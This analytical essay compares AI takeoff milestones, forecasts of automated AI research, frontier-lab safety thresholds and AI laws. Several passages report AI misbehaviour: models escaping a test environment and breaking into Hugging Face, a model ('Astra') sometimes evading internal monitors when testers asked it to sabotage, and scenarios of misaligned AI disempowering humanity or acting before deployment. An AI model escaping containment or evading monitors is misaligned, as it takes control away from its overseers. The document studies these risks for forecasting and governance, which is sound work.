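Takeoff would count as fast in the second economy, even though people there would have seen several years of extraordinary growth. In the first economy, nobody could call takeoff slow until output had completed its four-year doubling, which is late for anyone who wanted to use the answer to prepare.

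Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* turns the test into a ratio of each doubling time to the next. If output takes 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. In 2017 Christiano expected ratios of about 2. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 before they settled slightly below 2. By Davidson's calculations, no ratio between 1100 and 2019 was above 2.7, so a ratio of 4 would be a sharper acceleration than the industrial revolution.

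Davidson's main measure is the time from when AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earn from them, to when it can automate all of them. The measure does not include economic growth.

### Two ways to time the same takeoff

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) applies this measure to the whole economy and then to AI research alone. The probabilities below assume that AGI arrives by 2100.

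| Time from 20% to 100% | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

Takeoff looks slower in AI research than in the whole economy, although Davidson expects AI to automate research sooner. Suppose AI can do 20% of AI research in 2027 and all of it in 2031, and 20% of the whole economy's cognitive tasks in 2029 and all of them in 2032. Takeoff then lasts four years in research and three in the economy, because AI reaches 20% two years earlier in research but 100% only one year earlier.

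Someone who waits for the 20% mark in the economy would miss those two years. By then, Davidson expects AI to have automated 20% to 40% of AI research, making that research about 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. These are guesses from 2023, and Davidson says they could easily change.

Actual use would take longer still. Davidson guesses that AI might go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years, but that companies would take about ten years to go from using it for 20% of tasks to more than 95%. But an AGI that doesn't have the goals its developers intended might not wait for anyone to deploy it, so its effects could be very sudden.

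Davidson warns that economic signs can lag behind dangerous capabilities. In an extreme case, to which he gives a 15% chance, AI capable of disempowering humanity will exist before AI adds $3 trillion a year to the world economy, not counting its work on AI research. Workers received about half of the world's roughly $100 trillion output, so $3 trillion corresponds to only 6% of cognitive tasks.

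He doesn't go higher than 15% because he expects such an AI to be capable of at least 60% of cognitive tasks, which would be worth about $30 trillion a year. The economy would have to be using less than a tenth of what the AI could do. Companies will also be trying hard to make money from AI, while many people try to stop it from taking power. But a 15% chance of missing a catastrophe is very high for a warning system, and the estimate covers only disempowerment by AI. An AI might need far fewer skills to help a small group start an epidemic.

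### Kokotajlo's argument against GDP

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, made the general case against growth milestones in 2020. Kokotajlo argues as follows:

1. People who want to reduce the risk from AI must act before the *point of no return*, when they lose most of their ability to do so. This may come well before an AI takes power, for example when a company deploys the system that later does.
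2. A sharp rise in world growth in the next few decades would almost certainly be an effect of AI capabilities, and would follow them after a delay.
3. The point of no return would also be an effect of AI capabilities, with a delay of its own.
4. The two effects may need different capabilities, and the delays may differ too.
5. Growth could therefore rise years before the point of no return or years after it. Anyone who expects them to come together has to explain why.

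Even if AI learns ordinary work first, as Erdil and Barnett expect, the point of no return could come before rapid growth, because some skills take longer than others to have an effect. Suppose that in 2028 AI has the skills to transform the economy, but companies need five years to design products and build factories, so growth takes off in 2033. In 2030 another AI has the skills to help a political faction seize power, and the faction needs only a year. The point of no return then comes in 2031, two years before the growth.

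Cost could have a similar effect. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that costs $1 million a day to run. At $365 million a year it couldn't replace office workers, but a government or rich faction could easily afford one as an adviser. Regulation could also cause delay. The LessWrong post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* suggests that governments might keep AI out of housing and medicine, so very capable systems would exist without making everyone rich.

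Kokotajlo also thinks that if an AI's opponents are a small group of worried researchers, it may only have to persuade governments to keep ignoring them, rather than conquer anything. An AI company that dismisses the risk could use its latest model to persuade governments in the same way, even if the model had no goals of its own. This is more speculative than the point about delays, and Kokotajlo doesn't claim that any one of the scenarios is likely. The argument requires only that some of them could plausibly happen before growth rises.

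Kokotajlo would judge the speed of takeoff by conditions before the point of no return rather than by growth. Takeoff is slower if there are smaller failures to learn from, the leading AIs differ from one another, many people are worried, several groups have advanced AI, and the world is already changing in strange ways. Takeoff would be slow by these conditions but fast by Christiano's test if profitable AI products had alarmed everyone for years, and factories took so long to build that annual growth then jumped from 3% straight to 300%.

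### The fork

Kokotajlo also sketches a shorter argument. If AI acquires the strategically important skills together, a fast takeoff is more likely, and growth will rise too late to be useful. If it acquires them at different times, the skills that speed up the economy may come before or after the dangerous ones, so growth is a poor guide to danger.

The first half leaves out an important case, in which AI acquires the skills together but slowly, getting a little better at hacking, bookkeeping and research every year for 20 years. In this case, growth would rise along with the danger, so it would be a reasonable warning. A defender who relies on the correlations between AI's test scores is thinking of slow progress of this kind, and Kokotajlo says only that shared skills make a fast takeoff *more likely*.

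Even if AI's skills in AI research, biology and cyber offence develop separately from its skill at ordinary work, economic growth could still be a good early warning, as long as skill at ordinary work reliably came first. But skill at cyber offence already seems to have come before broad economic competence, so a defender can't rely on that order for all three fields.

The fork is therefore a weaker argument than the one about delays, which applies even when AI's skills improve slowly and together. In that case, growth statistics still reflect what AI could do some years earlier.

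In a later comment on the post, Kokotajlo reports that Christiano responded to the point about delays and still expected growth to rise before the point of no return. Christiano thought companies would develop AI products much faster than past products, and could speed up the economy in the months or years before substantially better AI arrived. Kokotajlo found this helpful but wasn't convinced, and wished more people had replied.

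Recent revenue growth gives Christiano some support. In July, Wiblin (2026) put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at more than $50 billion a year, growing at an eightfold annual rate (*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). Two more years at that rate would bring it to $3.2 trillion, slightly more than the economic effect in Davidson's 15% estimate. The companies' products have sold this quickly without waiting for new factories or decades of reorganisation.

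But the extrapolation shouldn't be trusted very far. Wiblin also notes that if Anthropic's recent trend continued, its revenue would equal the world's current GDP in early 2028. $50 billion is only about 0.05% of world output. AI progress at Anthropic has apparently doubled in speed, while the effect on economic growth is still hard to see. The delay that worries Kokotajlo is therefore real, though it may turn out to be short.

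### Conquest before growth

Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They also dominated the oceans and controlled or coerced many coastal kingdoms in Africa and Asia. In Kokotajlo's view, other societies could by then do little to stop Europe from dominating the world. Yet world output was still following roughly its earlier trend. The industrial revolution began around 1760, and world growth didn't pick up much until about 1850.

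Davidson's figures broadly agree. The doubling of output that ended in 1500 took 539 years and the one that ended in 1820 took 223 years, so growth averaged about 0.13% and 0.31% a year. An economist of the time could hardly have noticed this acceleration, let alone inferred from it who would control the oceans. In the doubling that ended in 1913, growth averaged about 2.1% a year.

Christiano has described slow takeoff as similar to the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the 150 years from 1700 to 1850 would take 1.5 to 15 years, so even a slow takeoff might leave a long gap between a decisive shift in power and a visible rise in growth.

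The example proves that such a gap is possible, but is little evidence of how likely it is. Kokotajlo chose one case out of many and admits that it is far from a perfect match. It isn't clear, for instance, what corresponds to a misaligned AI, or whether sailing ships should be compared to future AI or to the internet. Disease, which had nothing to do with European technology, also did much of the damage in the Americas. Christiano objected to the example too, and Kokotajlo takes his objection seriously but doesn't explain it.

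An AI attempting conquest would also depend on the economy in ways that Cortés didn't, because it would need chips, power stations and people to maintain them. It might therefore have to wait for some economic growth before it could do without human help. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes self-sufficiency as a separate milestone, reached when a population of AIs could survive and grow indefinitely without people. Cotra thinks this could plausibly happen within five to ten years.

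### Milestones inside an AI company

Forecasters who worry about the software feedback loop often choose milestones in AI research instead. The best known is the AI Futures Project's *automated coder*, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Later milestones include a *superhuman AI researcher* and *top-expert-dominating AI*, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

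Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a simple way to date the automated coder. They start with how many times faster AI makes a company's coding, subtract 1, and assume that the result doubles at a steady rate. If U is the speed-up now, U* the speed-up at which the coder arrives and D the doubling time, then

time left = D × log₂((U* − 1) ÷ (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final speed-up of 20, which gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. Each of the other rows replaces one of these numbers with an alternative mentioned in the update.

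| Assumption | Months from August 2026 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| The coder needs a speed-up of 32, not 20 | 25 | September 2028 |
| The doubling time is 3.5 months, not 5 | 15 | November 2027 |
| The current speed-up is 1.04, not 2 | 44 | April 2030 |

Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 hardly matters because the speed-up is growing so quickly. Uncertainty about the current speed-up matters more. The estimate of 1.04 comes from a METR study that probably underestimated the effect, since people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo regards 1.04 as roughly a lower limit.

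A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that how much AI speeds up a programmer doesn't show how well it can work alone, since the company may still produce nothing once the programmer leaves. The reply was that AI is gradually taking over more of the work, so the speed-up still indicates how close AI is to doing all of it.

Cotra's post on Planned Obsolescence measures AI's independence directly, by what would happen if all the people disappeared. Modern machines make a farm many times more productive, but without people it would produce nothing. AI reaches *adequacy* in a field when it could make some progress alone, however slowly. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people, and *supremacy* when progress would speed up without the people. If an AI company's normal rate of progress is 100 and would fall to 40 without AI, then AI has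 reached parity if the rate without people would be above 40, and supremacy if it would be above 100.

| Rate of progress without people | Milestone reached |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 10 | Adequacy |
| 50 | Parity |
| 80 | Parity, and Cotra's "full automation" of AI research |
| 105 | Supremacy |

Full automation here means that losing the technical staff would slow progress by less than 25%, a threshold that Cotra calls arbitrary. The automated coder milestone is similar to parity but covers only coding. This limit is important because, as Wiblin points out, staff spend less of their time coding as AI takes it over.

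In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt reports that AI agents he tested did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on software engineering (SWE) projects whose results were easy to check. On a difficult AI research task, they made only between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mainly because they were bad at finding and choosing ideas. An automated coder could therefore arrive well before an automated researcher.

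### The latest dates

Some forecasters give dates for both a research milestone and a much broader one. The broad milestones in this table concern what AI can do, so they resemble Davidson's 100% mark rather than Christiano's doubling of output.

| Forecaster | AI research | Broad ability |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder: mid-2028. Superhuman AI researcher: December 2028 | Top-expert-dominating AI: November 2028 |
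| Lifland | Automated coder: mid-2030 | Top-expert-dominating AI: about mid-2033 |
| Cotra | Parity in AI research: in about four years | Better than the best experts at all remote work: early 2030s |

The automated coder dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April. The group's August update moved its forecasts slightly earlier. Kokotajlo's other two dates are the August medians as a reader quoted them. The reader pointed out that their order is odd, since an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything should already be good at AI research. Lifland's broad date is his January median of early 2035, minus the year and a half by which the April update shortened the group's forecasts. Mogensen and Stockton give Cotra's broad date in *Beyond benchmarks* and add that she expects the automation of physical work to follow within a year or two.

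In the spring, Greenblatt put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, about twice his previous estimate.

Kokotajlo expects broad ability within months of the automated coder, so the choice of milestone makes little difference to his forecast. Lifland expects a gap of about three years. If Kokotajlo is right, a warning based on broad ability would come only a few months late, but in such a fast takeoff those months could be most of the time available. If Lifland is right, it would come years late, but people would have more time to notice the danger in other ways.

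Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and the same precise definition of an automated coder, but the median dates in their April forecasts were still two years apart. Both forecasts also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so they couldn't be tested if a government slowed it down.

The research forecasts also use economic evidence. The AI Futures Project uses three methods to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, based on the speed-up in coding, METR's time horizons and the leading AI company's revenue. All three gave similar dates in August, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the same people chose the numbers for each method and admit they may have leaned towards their existing views. Readers also objected that revenue can rise without better AI, such as when a company sells more of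 the same model, and that competition can hold revenue down while AI improves.

### All tasks or all occupations

The wording of a milestone can strongly affect AI researchers' forecasts. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for all occupations becoming fully automatable. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) highlights this gap of about 70 years.

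The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations can't come from slow adoption, because respondents were told to consider only whether automation was feasible. It also makes little sense as a forecast. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation. Respondents may have thought of short, separate pieces of work when they read "task", and of a nurse or a judge when they read "occupation". The previous year's survey gave 2060 as the date for all tasks. A year of startling progress, including the release of ChatGPT, moved that date by 13 years, far less than the change in wording did.

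The surveys also asked about AI research. In the 2016 round, respondents expected machines to take over the work of truck drivers, shop assistants and surgeons before that of AI researchers. Davidson expects nearly the opposite, and recent evidence supports that view, at least for the coding parts of research. People may overestimate how hard their own job is to automate because they know its difficulties. The surveys are now outdated as forecasts, but they are a good reason to distrust any median date quoted without the exact survey question.

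### How to settle a forecast

A forecast is most useful if everyone can later agree whether it came true, and this is the main strength of milestones such as GDP and revenue. Governments publish GDP regardless of what AI companies want, and no single company can distort it much. Companies listed on a stock market also have to publish their revenue. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked for forecasts of such measures, including unemployment and, once it became public, Anthropic's quarterly revenue, because nobody can fully trust the surveys behind estimates of the coding speed-up.

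Milestones inside a company are much harder to settle. No company will dismiss all its engineers to find out whether it has an automated coder. Cotra doesn't expect anyone to notice when AI first becomes adequate at research, because nobody would hand the work over to an AI that could barely do it. She thinks adequacy is very close and wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that AI had already reached it. The company also has the best evidence, which it may have good commercial reasons to keep secret.

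Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but the prediction was too vague to test as stated. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt made it more precise and then gave it about a 6% chance of coming true.

Forecasting sites write down in advance what would settle a question. Metaculus's best-known question about AGI requires a single system to pass a long, adversarial Turing test, score highly on tests of knowledge and programming, and direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car. Anyone could check these conditions, but an AI that had automated all of AI research would still fail if it couldn't direct a robot to build the car. On 4 September a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog gave Metaculus's median date for AGI as February 2033, more than four years after Kokotajlo's median date for top-expert-dominating AI. Some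 of that difference may come from the robot requirement rather than from disagreement about automating research.

GDP also has problems as a milestone. Statisticians revise their figures, and a revision could decide whether output had doubled in four years if the first estimate showed it multiplying by 1.98. A recovery from a war or a pandemic can look like a boom, so Davidson excludes such recoveries when he uses 5% growth as the start of takeoff. Totals can hide large changes in particular jobs. For example, GDP didn't show computers replacing typists, though an annual count of workers in each occupation would have.

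Some economic milestones avoid the delay in growth statistics, but only by giving up the public figures that make GDP and revenue attractive as milestones. Cotra's definition of transformative AI depends on how fast the economy would grow if everyone used the software, which no statistician measures. Davidson says that most of the quantities behind his own measure, including the share of cognitive tasks AI can perform, are not straightforward to measure.

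In a June newsletter, Epoch AI similarly complained that people forecasting AI research extrapolate trends that are easy to measure, rather than estimating how close AI is to doing the research itself. Independent evaluators could partly solve this by checking milestones inside companies, as METR did at Anthropic. But as long as companies can redact the most informative evidence, outsiders will have to rely on the companies' word for much of the answer.

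## Which thresholds govern safety decisions

A misleading definition of AGI does little harm if nobody uses it to decide when to take precautions, and on the whole AI companies don't. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies contain *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. The nine include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, none of which sets its thresholds by revenue, economic output or AI's share of wages.

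### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers almost exactly the three fields, though it groups chemistry with biology. It sets two thresholds in each.

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known weapon | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the laboratory work for a threat without people |
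| Cyber offence | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
| AI research | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

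OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold in biology or cyber offence. For High in AI research, it requires only better security. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, and it promises to halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

OpenAI chose these fields by asking what could cause "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The dollar figure measures potential losses, not earnings from the skill. The harm must also be plausible, measurable, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

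The framework affected a decision in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cyber offence. OpenAI then began monitoring all use of the model with tools. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models do. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

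We can't attribute the whole delay to the threshold, because OpenAI was also responding to an accident. In July, some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra was not involved and was the first model rated Critical. The models that broke in were therefore below the Critical threshold, which suggests that the threshold was too high to prevent serious incidents, even if it was low enough to prevent the far greater harm it was meant for.

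OpenAI released Astra on 3 September after judging its new safeguards sufficient. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, objects that the company was improvising. OpenAI had said it would update the framework before any model reached Critical, but hadn't changed it since April 2025. OpenAI conceded in August that it needed a broader approach. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a further framework, under which it would document the risks before continuing any large reinforcement learning run.

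### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one careful company might let less careful ones set the pace. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

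Anthropic's threshold for known biological and chemical weapons resembles OpenAI's. An AI crosses it if it significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic then blocks dangerous requests, protects the model from theft and pays people to find ways around its defences. An AI crosses the threshold for new weapons, which Anthropic revised in May, if a well-funded team could use the AI in place of one of the world's few leading specialists. Anthropic suggests there may be hundreds of these specialists. If there were 500, each earning $500,000, their pay would equal about 0.002% of American wages.

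For AI research, Anthropic considers its threshold met if either of two things happens:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
- AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling means making two years of progress in one. If effective computing power (the combined effect of more chips and better software) normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October is about twice the earlier pace, which is almost exactly at this threshold. Whether Anthropic has crossed it depends on the choice of baseline and on how much of the acceleration came from automation. Crossing it would require Anthropic to log and analyse all critical development work, pursue ambitious security projects, and publish a risk report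 that at least one outside expert has reviewed.

Anthropic's table has no separate threshold for cyber offence, although the company blocks some hacking requests. So even companies that worry about the same dangers don't agree on which ones need a formal threshold.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers AI research, biology and cyber offence. The company has published four versions since May 2024, most recently in April 2026. For each threshold, the framework recommends a level of protection against model theft, on a scale from RAND.

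| Field | What triggers the threshold | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and similar weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | 2+ |
| Cyber offence | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at the same scale | 2+ |
| AI research, acceleration | Has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
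| AI research, automation | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | 4 |

Google DeepMind sets the strictest security for AI research, although it has the smallest wage share of the three fields in the government's survey. The company reasons that someone who stole a model able to automate AI research could soon build much more dangerous systems, whereas defenders can use AI to adapt to a stolen hacking model. The April version also added lower thresholds for some significant but not severe dangers. Before the company releases a model that reaches one of the main thresholds, staff have to write a *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

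### How money still affects the thresholds

The cost conditions in the AI research thresholds do involve pay. Anthropic counts an AI as competitive if it costs no more than five times as much as the staff it could replace. Google DeepMind requires "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs".

Suppose a company pays its researchers $1 billion a year, and an AI could do all their work for $4 billion. The AI meets Anthropic's cost condition, which sets a limit of $5 billion in this case, but not Google DeepMind's. If the researchers' pay halves, Anthropic's limit falls to $2.5 billion and the same AI no longer qualifies. A government that wanted to overtake its rivals might still pay the $4 billion.

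This is a minor flaw, because both companies also have a threshold for faster progress that doesn't mention cost. The cost condition also uses wages differently from an economic definition of AGI. It compares an AI's cost with the pay of the people the AI would replace, so their share of the economy doesn't matter.

Competition probably matters more. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Google DeepMind considers whether other public models have the same ability and weaker safeguards. This makes sense for a single release, because a second copy of a dangerous tool adds less danger than the first. But if each company relaxes its safeguards because another has done so, all may end up with weaker safeguards than any of them wanted.

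### What the laws measure

GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for the main laws on advanced AI. The laws add other kinds of threshold, because a government must decide which companies to regulate before it knows what their models can do.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must define levels for each risk at least partly by what the model can do. The code lists automated AI research as a capability to consider, but not as one of the four risks.

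California's SB 53 applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The law covers only certain causes, including expert-level help with biological weapons, cyberattacks that an AI carries out without meaningful human oversight, and an AI escaping its developer's control. Large developers must publish the capability thresholds they use, but the law doesn't set those thresholds.

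New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

| Kind of threshold | Example | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 10^25 operations in the EU, 10^26 in California | Which models the law covers |
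| Revenue | $500 million a year in California and New York | Which companies have the heaviest duties |
| Damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries in California, thousands in OpenAI's framework | Which dangers count |
| Capability | Helping a novice make a known weapon | When stronger safeguards begin |

Computing power is easy to measure before training ends, but it becomes a worse guide to capability as software improves. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now will take only 10^25 in a little over two years. A damage threshold doesn't become outdated as software improves, but nobody can test a model for the number of people it will kill. Someone has to work out which capabilities could cause that much damage, and this step requires most of the difficult judgement.

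The choice of damage threshold also makes a large difference. NotPetya caused an estimated $10 billion of damage, which is far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's framework but would be ten times California's threshold if all of it counted as property damage. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to explain how it complies with the new laws. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that this one uses a lower threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also relies on the legal limits for computing power, which the older framework does not.

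The second framework may matter more in court, because OpenAI could face penalties in California for breaking it, according to Not For Private Gain. But Not For Private Gain also says that this framework leaves out the promise to stop development at the Critical threshold. If so, OpenAI's most demanding threshold is also one of the hardest to enforce.

California's $500 million revenue threshold is the closest American law comes to the mistake this argument warns about. It sensibly spares small companies paperwork. But a company could raise billions from investors, automate AI research and sell nothing, and California would give it lighter duties than a company with a much weaker model and many customers. In the EU, the European Commission may consider how many businesses use a model when deciding whether it poses a systemic risk, but this is only one of several criteria, so a model can qualify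 without any customers.

A newer proposal focuses on AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested legislation that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. It would also require outside testing and let the government block risky training. An increase in ability would trigger the wait, even if the model could do little paid work.

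Time horizons are doubling about every 110 days. At that rate, the time horizon of the best public models would rise from 27 hours to between 39 and 48 hours during such a wait. Evaluators would have a short but useful period to test a model before it affected its successor. The rule would also need a definition of "much stronger", because a broad average of test scores could miss a model that had improved only at AI research, the skill that matters most for this rule.

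### The promise to help a rival

The main counterexample is OpenAI's Charter, which bases a safety decision on an economic definition of AGI. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if that rival gets close enough to AGI. OpenAI gives a typical trigger as "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", where success means reaching AGI as the Charter defines it.

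It isn't clear that the promise still holds. OpenAI published new principles in April 2026, the month it ended the AGI provision in its agreement with Microsoft. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reports that the new principles don't mention stepping aside. Instead, OpenAI says in them that it expects to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". But the Charter was still on the company's website in August.

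If the new principles replaced the promise, the economic definition no longer controls any major safety decision that OpenAI has publicly described. Critics could still object that OpenAI had abandoned an important commitment, but not that the definition had misdirected it.

The promise may still apply. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its restructured company would adopt the Charter as its principles. The group wants OpenAI to confirm the promise and explain how it would carry it out.

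In that case, the definition could matter a great deal. A rival whose AI could hack almost anything but do little other work would not trigger the promise, but one that had automated AI research might, because it could use that ability to reach AGI within two years. The forecast in the trigger therefore partly corrects the definition's weakness, but it helps much less with biology and cyber offence.

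The trigger may already have been met. Kokotajlo's August median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is November 2028, less than two years away. By that forecast, some company has a better-than-even chance of building a system at least close to the Charter's AGI within two years. But OpenAI could say that it is in the lead itself, that no rival shares its values, or that the forecast is wrong. Since the Charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", it is hard to imagine OpenAI having to stop against its will.

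Anthropic's commitment about competitors is narrower than OpenAI's and uses a different threshold. If Anthropic is about to build a model that crosses its AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This applies when Anthropic is in the lead, whereas OpenAI's promise applies when OpenAI is behind. Anthropic's commitment also doesn't require measuring how much of the economy the model could run.

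### Why one trigger is enough

Reaching Critical in one field was enough to require the strongest safeguards. OpenAI didn't average Astra's hacking ability with its ability in biology. The threshold for cyber offence has two conditions, and Astra needed to meet only one of them.

A weighted sum, by contrast, lets weakness in one field offset strength in another. Suppose each field is scored from 0 to 100, and experts consider a score of 80 in any field dangerous. A model scores 95 in cyber offence and 20 in each of the other two fields. With equal weights, its overall score is 45, well below 80, but its weakness in biology doesn't make it any less able to hack hospitals.

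Lowering the threshold for the average doesn't solve the problem. To catch every model that scores 80 in one field, even if it scores zero in the other two, the threshold would have to be about 27. A model that scored 30 in all three fields would then exceed it despite being far from dangerous in any of them, and people would soon learn to ignore the test.

With separate triggers, a company also knows which safeguards it needs. It can respond to a dangerous score in biology by blocking certain laboratory questions, and to one in AI research by guarding the model against theft and watching how employees use it. It can't tell which of these it needs from an average of 45 or 80.

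The fields aren't completely independent. A model that can hack well and work alone for a long time might disable the monitoring that protects against every other danger. OpenAI therefore treats some abilities, such as long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, as reasons for extra precautions once a model reaches High or Critical in a main field.

Separate triggers can miss a high total risk. Suppose a company acts if any one danger adds at least 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. A model that adds 0.6 points through hacking triggers action, but one that adds 0.4 points in each of three independent ways doesn't, although its total is about 1.2 points. Judging total risk requires some kind of sum.

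### A single index weighted by risk

A government could weight each of an AI's abilities by how much danger it creates, instead of by wages, and add them up. This index would give cyber offence far more weight than bookkeeping, and the public might find it easier to follow than a dozen separate thresholds.

Nobody knows the right weights for biology and cyber offence. Suppose better AI adds between 0.01 and 1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a pandemic as costly as COVID-19, which cost the US about $16 trillion. The expected cost is then between $1.6 billion and $160 billion a year. Suppose it also leads to between one and ten extra attacks like NotPetya each year, at $10 billion each. Biology's share of the combined weight could then be anywhere from under 2% to 94%.

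Experts could narrow these ranges, but the weights would keep changing. A better vaccine would reduce the danger from biology, and faster software repairs would reduce the danger from hacking. Much of the danger from AI research comes from making the other dangers arrive sooner, so its weight would depend on theirs. Adding it to them could count the same harm twice.

Danger also doesn't rise evenly with ability. An AI that improves from 20 to 40 on a biology test may still be useless to a terrorist, while an improvement from 75 to 80 might remove the last obstacle. A fixed weight per point treats the first change as four times as important. Companies could exploit the index by training a model to do worse at biology so that it could get better at hacking without raising its overall score.

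Separate thresholds also depend on difficult judgements, such as where 80 should be on the scale. But biologists can argue about the biology threshold without agreeing with security experts about how harmful pandemics are compared with cyberattacks. If the biologists set theirs wrong, the cyber threshold still works. A rough estimate of total risk could be a useful check on models that are just below several thresholds, as long as it could only add precautions.

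### When the share of paid work is itself the danger

The case for economic thresholds is much stronger for dangers that grow as AI takes over paid work. Employers and governments have to treat workers reasonably well partly because they need their labour, which workers can withdraw by striking, resigning or moving abroad. An AI that can replace most workers could weaken this protection without hacking anything or helping anyone make a weapon.

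In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues develop this into an argument about existential risk. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they depended on people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. As AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens, and people could gradually lose influence even if no AI tried to seize power.

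The losses may also reinforce one another. Companies that depend less on workers can spend their profits on lobbying, and a government that depends less on workers' taxes has less reason to resist them. Any country or company that kept people in charge might fall behind its competitors. Kulveit and colleagues think this could eventually leave people unable to reverse the process or even meet their basic needs.

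Wages matter here because the fall in workers' share of income roughly measures how much bargaining power they have lost. In a hypothetical country, the government raises $100 billion a year in tax, $80 billion from workers and $20 billion from companies. If all the workers went on strike for a month, the government would lose about $6.7 billion from their taxes alone. If AI then took over three quarters of the paid work and the proportions reversed, the same strike would cost the government only about $1.7 billion.

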